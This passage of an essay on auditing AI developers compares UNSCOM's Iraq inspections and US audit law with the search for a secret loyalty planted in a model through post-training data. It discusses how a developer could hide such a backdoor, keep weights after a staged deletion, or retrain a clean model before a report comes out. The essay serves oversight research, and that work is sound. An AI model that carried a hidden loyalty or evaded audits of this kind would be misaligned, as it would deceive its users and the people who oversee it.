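The governments that supplied this information had their own interests. During the car-park stand-off in 1991, the inspectors briefed the US State Department on the seized documents by satellite phone for two days, until UN officials in New York found out and ordered them to stop. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991) described the UN as embarrassed.

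In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Those forces' communications could reveal both where Iraq had hidden a missile and where its president would be. The reports gave some support to Iraq's long-standing complaint that inspections were a cover for spying, and made it harder for UNSCOM's defenders to present it as neutral.

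Much of this dependence arose because national governments supplied most of UNSCOM's personnel and paid their salaries. In 1999 UNSCOM recommended that the UN employ most of the staff itself, and UNMOVIC adopted this arrangement.

An auditor of an AI developer could have the same problem if a rival company or a government gave her tips. Either may know something useful, but may also want trade secrets or a pretext to hurt the developer. She can accept information from anyone as long as she gives nothing in return, and she should record where each lead came from so that a court or a second audit team can judge it.

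### Weapons that Iraq destroyed in secret

In the summer of 1991, after the first inspections, Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had been hiding, although the Security Council had ordered it to destroy them under supervision. UNSCOM thought Iraq had deliberately destroyed them in a way that would stop anyone from establishing exactly what it had destroyed.

Iraq disclosed in March 1992 that it had destroyed missiles and warheads, and then lied about the details. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles, rather than the real number of 83, to hide its attempts to build its own missiles. It also showed inspectors the supposed remains of 45 chemical warheads. It later admitted that only 20 were chemical, and that it had planted about 25 extra nose cones to conceal its biological warheads.

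As a result, Iraq could not prove its case even when it was telling the truth. In 1999 UNSCOM still could not account for about 500 bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed, or 550 shells filled with mustard agent that it said it had lost. UNSCOM also had no documents confirming that Iraq had destroyed more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel. It concluded that it could not verify Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons, which is much weaker than concluding that the claim was false.

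People who later used UNSCOM's figures did not always distinguish gaps in Iraq's accounts from evidence of surviving weapons. In March 2003 UNMOVIC used the 1999 report as one of two starting points for its list of unresolved issues. Intelligence assessments also drew on the gaps UNSCOM had found. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 congressional report, quotes an assessment that cited UNSCOM's estimate that before the Gulf War Iraq could have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted. Supporters of the invasion treated such gaps as evidence that stockpiles still existed twelve years later.

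Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the post-invasion search for weapons in Iraq for much of 2004. In October of that year, he told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. PBS (2004) reported that he had expected to find more.

An auditor should therefore be careful with the phrase "unaccounted for". If the fictional developer has deleted a dataset and cannot show what it contained, she should report that and refuse to certify the model, but she should not say that the company is hiding evidence of a secret loyalty unless she has other grounds for it.

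A missing record can justify refusing to certify that a country has disarmed without justifying an accusation that it still has weapons. Iraq tried to exploit this difference in August 1998, when it demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled most of the information and had a duty to disclose it. UNSCOM was right to withhold a clean report for that reason, but the same reasoning would have been a poor argument that the weapons existed.

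### How much evasion proves

Duelfer and another former UNSCOM official, Richard Spertzel, told the Washington File (2002) that Iraq had a well-developed structure for hiding banned weapons programmes. They had watched Iraq conceal such programmes for years, but like many others, they inferred too much about what it was still concealing.

Iraq had other things to hide. Duelfer concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of his 2004 report, that Saddam Hussein wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to make the weapons again. That gave Saddam a reason to protect documents and expertise. He also had to consider his own safety. According to PBS, he and his advisers believed that such weapons had helped Iraq win its war with Iran in the 1980s, so he may not have wanted his neighbours to be sure that he had none.

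Suppose the fictional developer deletes a dataset the night before the auditor arrives. She considers three explanations, and the numbers here are invented.

| What the company is hiding | Her belief before the deletion | Chance that such a company would delete the dataset | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret loyalty | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Something else, such as pirated books | 40% | 60% | 60% |
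| Nothing | 50% | 16% | 20% |

The overall chance of a deletion is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.40. Secret loyalty contributes 0.08 of this, or 20%.

She should now be fairly confident that the company is hiding something, because the probability has risen from 50% to 80%. But a secret loyalty is still unlikely. Deletion is strong evidence of a particular offence only if companies with other secrets, or no secrets, would rarely do it.

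Iraq obstructed inspectors repeatedly, but one policy of concealment could explain every incident, so each new one was not necessarily fresh evidence of weapons. Likewise, a second deletion of records by an AI company would add less evidence than the first, because a company with a policy of hiding things will hide many of them, whatever its reason.

Specific evidence should raise an auditor's suspicion much more. Suppose the auditor finds an order from the chief executive's office for training examples that favour one supplier. If the auditor had a 50% chance of finding such an order at a company with a secret loyalty and a 2% chance at any other, her estimate of the probability that this company has one would rise from 20% to about 86%. The growth medium was evidence of this kind, because there were very few innocent explanations for 39 tonnes of it in large drums.

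An organisation's willingness to be inspected is also evidence that it has little to hide. Duelfer said in 2004 that Iraq's decision to readmit inspectors had been a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. An auditor should apply this cautiously to a developer, since a chief executive who is confident that nobody can find the loyalty might also welcome an audit.

### What an AI auditor would lack

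The inspectors could find physical traces of what Iraq had done. In the late 1990s, laboratories detected breakdown products of nerve agents, in particular VX, on fragments of warheads that Iraq claimed never to have filled with chemical agents. By contrast, a deleted training example may leave no readable trace except its effect on the weights, which auditors struggle to interpret. It is also harder to verify that a model has been destroyed. UNSCOM blew up the Al Hakam factory in June 1996, and there was no other copy, but a developer could delete a disloyal model in front of an auditor and keep the weights on another drive.

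No private auditor has the backing of the Security Council. Tucker thinks Iraq accepted the original inspection terms only under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. Even so, it deceived UNSCOM for years while sanctions damaged its economy. In most cases, a developer that refuses an audit would face fines or lost customers at worst. However, its chief executive has no army to obstruct auditors. An engineer who talks risks her career rather than her life, and a court can order the company to hand over its servers.

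UNSCOM also had more people than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff for all its work. UNSCOM employed over 200 long-term staff and brought in an average of 700 visiting experts a year. Its budget of about $35 million a year did not include the salaries governments paid.

UNSCOM considered it one of its greatest weaknesses that it lacked people with long experience of Iraq's programmes. Chemical inspectors usually stayed for three months and needed about two of them to learn how Iraq's chemical industry worked, so they became really efficient only when they were about to leave. If AI evaluators take as long to understand a developer, Transluce's six-week stay at OpenAI will end before its staff understand the company, and Apollo's four months will give it about two months of fully effective work.

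## What an auditor can do with a finding against the chief executive

The inspectors in Iraq reported to the Security Council, so they didn't have to rely on the Iraqi government to act on their findings. An AI auditor may have to rely on the company that gives her access, because it often reads her report before anyone else does.

Suppose the auditor finds the 250 suspect examples at the fictional developer and, out of courtesy, sends the chief executive a draft of her report. On the earlier estimate, 64 chips could repeat post-training in about five hours, so he could have a clean model in service by the next morning. He could also delete the old checkpoints, work out which of the five engineers had talked, and let her access expire. The report's next reader would then have no way to confirm the finding.

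### The sequence in American company law

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1995 by adding Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The section (§ 78j–1 of the U.S. Code) sets out what a listed company's financial auditor must do if she finds signs of an illegal act.

1. She determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
2. She informs "the appropriate level of the management" and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
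3. She reports directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken proper remedial action, and she expects to resign or depart from her standard report as a result.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send her a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, she has one more business day to give the SEC her own report. She can choose to resign, but she still owes the SEC the report by the same deadline.

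A board that receives the auditor's report on a Monday must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC by Wednesday. Private parties can't sue the audit firm over what it tells the SEC in that report, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send it.

The earlier steps are weaker. The law sets no deadline for management and the board to fix the problem, and a chief executive has no manager above him. The PCAOB's fraud standard helps with the second weakness by having auditors report fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee.

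Section 10A would not help METR or Apollo, because it covers only accounting firms that audit companies that have registered securities or applied to register them. An AI developer's accountants would come under it once the developer filed to list its shares. Even then, a secret loyalty might not break any law, or might affect the accounts too little to matter. A version for AI audits would need a different trigger, such as evidence of an undisclosed loyalty, and should bypass management when a leader is the suspect.

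### What accountants do when a company refuses access

A financial auditor who can't get the evidence she needs has three options. If the gap affects only a limited part of the accounts, she can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the missing evidence could undermine the accounts as a whole, she issues a disclaimer, a statement that she can't give an opinion. American standards ordinarily call for a disclaimer when the company itself has significantly restricted the audit. She can also resign.

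A listed American company publishes its auditor's opinion with its accounts. If she leaves, the company must announce her departure within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with her. The SEC generally rejects accounts if the auditor has qualified or disclaimed her opinion because the scope of her audit was limited. Investors can therefore react to an auditor's refusal before anyone knows the reason for it, as they did when EY would not sign Wirecard's accounts.

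AI evaluators can already disclose that a company withheld something, but no general rule stops the company from releasing the model anyway. Customers could penalize the developer themselves. For example, a ministry might refuse to buy any model whose auditor had disclaimed an opinion on secret loyalties. The auditor should also announce her publication date in advance, so that a missing report is as noticeable as a critical one.

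The auditor's choice between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer would depend on what the fictional developer withheld. If it withheld the system prompt for one consumer app, a qualified opinion would be enough. If it withheld the post-training data, she should disclaim an opinion, because all 250 suspect examples could be in that data.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's inquiry into the dismissal of Sam Altman shows how much an investigation depends on who commissions it and what they ask the investigators to decide. According to OpenAI, a special committee of its new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, three weeks after the old board dismissed Altman. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents, held dozens of interviews and briefed the committee several times.

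In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings, about 400 words long. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors' public announcement, in which they accused him of not being consistently candid with them, accurately gave their reasons. The summary includes no finding on whether the accusation was true, which is what an auditor would most need to determine.

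Criticism grew after the New Yorker investigated Altman in April 2026. NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying* quotes a message from the magazine's report, in which Altman suggested to Microsoft's chief executive a new board of "Bret, Larry Summers, Adam", and that "Bret handles the investigation". Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo became the new board. A suspect should have no say in who investigates him, even though not every choice here obviously favoured Altman, since D'Angelo had been one of the directors who dismissed him. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that six people involved in the review said it appeared designed to limit transparency.

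Accounts differ on whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) says the lawyers submitted one that OpenAI did not publish. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker, says the investigation ended without a written report. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings but no document, which fits the second account better.

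Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* that boards favour law firms for these inquiries because attorney-client privilege protects what the firms find. He also said that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. A privileged inquiry is therefore a poor substitute for an audit that outsiders are supposed to rely on.

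OpenAI said that the committee had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that many employees had cooperated. Altman complained about leaks by "people with an agenda", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, and apologised for how he had handled a dispute with a former director. The board also created an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, but announced it only when the review was over.

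More evidence has come out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A judge ordered Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, to produce a memo that the old board had read before dismissing Altman (MLex, 2025). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy, though he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not told the truth (KIOS, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit, but his claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the conversation between Altman and Murati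 is right.

Murati's testimony need not conflict with WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", because that finding is about the old board's motives. Altman could have misled a colleague about a safety review without that being the directors' reason for dismissing him. An auditor's instructions should therefore list the factual questions she must resolve and require a written answer to each.

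### Who should receive the finding

| Recipient | What they can do | If the chief executive controls the board |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Suspend him, protect records, hire their own lawyers | They may do nothing, or warn him |
| A regulator | Demand records, and in some cases testimony | Can still act, if it has the power and the will |
| Other evaluators | Check the finding and keep a copy of the evidence | Can still check it, but can't compel anyone |
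| The public | Stop buying, and press the authorities to act | Can still react, but he learns everything at once |

An auditor would naturally take the finding to the directors first, since only they can remove a chief executive without going to court. Gomez and colleagues explain that under the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, the results of a company's risk assessments also go to its board or an equivalent body. But formal independence is a weak test, because Section 10A bars audit committee members from taking consulting fees from the company or being affiliated with it, but doesn't exclude the chief executive's friends.

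*OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, makes a related complaint that nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also sit on the board of its for-profit company. This overlap is evidence of a conflict between the foundation's mission and investors' interests, but not of loyalty to Altman. An auditor would do better to ask who nominated each director and whether any of them has ever voted against the chief executive on something important.

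A regulator can read evidence that would be dangerous to publish. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help a malicious insider. It also notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Both arrangements rely on the developer to report. If the chief executive is the insider, the auditor needs her own right to contact the regulator.

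Publishing the finding is the option that a board controlled by the chief executive would find hardest to stop, though a company with redaction rights can still remove the evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An auditor who publishes also risks a libel suit, without the protection that Section 10A gives accountants.

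Sending the finding to several recipients at once protects against any one of them failing to act. Suppose a director, a regulator and a second evaluator would each act on it with a probability of 0.5, independently. The chance that at least one would act is 87.5%, and it would still be 75% if the director were loyal to the chief executive and did nothing. But if each recipient also had an independent 5% chance of warning the chief executive, the chance that he would be warned is about 14%. The auditor should therefore store copies of the evidence outside the company before she tells anyone.

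### Four conclusions an auditor could publish

Readers need to know how sure the auditor is and what she is accusing anyone of. Four standard conclusions would cover most cases.

| Conclusion | Proof it needs | The model meanwhile | The chief executive's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, with full access | Complete data, replayed post-training, matching weights in service, free choice of interviewees | Stays in service, with a new check after each update | None needed |
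| No conclusion, because the company refused access | A dated record of each request, the reason for refusal and any alternative the auditor offered | Stays out of sensitive government work | Grant access, or let a neutral expert judge the reason |
| Unexplained change | A discrepancy that a second team reproduces | Customers with sensitive uses go back to a version whose history checks out | Supply an innocent cause that the auditor can test |
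| Evidence of a directed act | The behaviour, the data that caused it, and at least two independent sources for who gave the order | The company withdraws it and preserves every copy as evidence | Full reply, as described below |

Auditors who report "no evidence" should give their detection rate next to those words. For example, if the same team used the same methods on test models and found four of ten loyalties that somebody else had planted, the report should include that figure.

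A finding of "unexplained change" should not name a culprit, because the cause may be innocent. A replayed training segment may fail to match because of faulty hardware, and data may be missing because a licence expired. Withdrawing the model altogether at this stage would be very expensive if the cause did turn out to be innocent. The fictional developer, with revenue of $20 billion a year, takes in about $770 million in two weeks. Moving a few ministries to an older version would cost far less and protect the customers with the most to lose.

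A directed act requires much stronger proof. In the earlier example of the deleted dataset, an order from the chief executive's office raised the auditor's estimate of a secret loyalty from 20% to about 86%. That would meet the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, but about one in seven such accusations would be false. Suppose she then finds that the favouritism disappears when the examples that were ordered are removed and post-training is repeated. She would expect this result at 60% of guilty companies and 5% of others. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, her estimate rises to about 99%.

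Even that figure applies only to whether the loyalty exists, not to who ordered it. Somebody else in the office could have sent the message, or an engineer with a grudge could have used the chief executive's account. The auditor therefore needs a second source, such as an engineer who heard the chief executive give the order in person.

The company should also stop using a withdrawn model internally, so the loyalty can't spread to its successor or distort the inquiry. An auditor can only recommend this, so the power to order it has to come from a regulator, a court or a contract the company signed beforehand.

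### How an accused chief executive can answer

WilmerHale faulted OpenAI's old board for firing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to address its concerns. He was back in charge within five days. A fair procedure might not have changed that, but it would have given the directors a record to cite.

The auditor should tell the chief executive about the allegation once the evidence is safe and before she publishes. Ten business days would usually give him time to respond, but she could shorten this if the model was doing serious harm. He should have his own lawyer and a technical expert who can rerun the auditor's tests on the preserved copies. He should also see the evidence against him, except details that would identify a witness. A retired judge could read those details and decide whether the chief executive could defend himself without seeing them. If he couldn't, the auditor would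 have to find other proof or publish a weaker conclusion.

The chief executive's reply should appear in full alongside the report. If he shows that a colleague used his account, the auditor should withdraw the finding against him as prominently as she made it. She should still leave the model out of service, because clearing him would not remove its loyalty.
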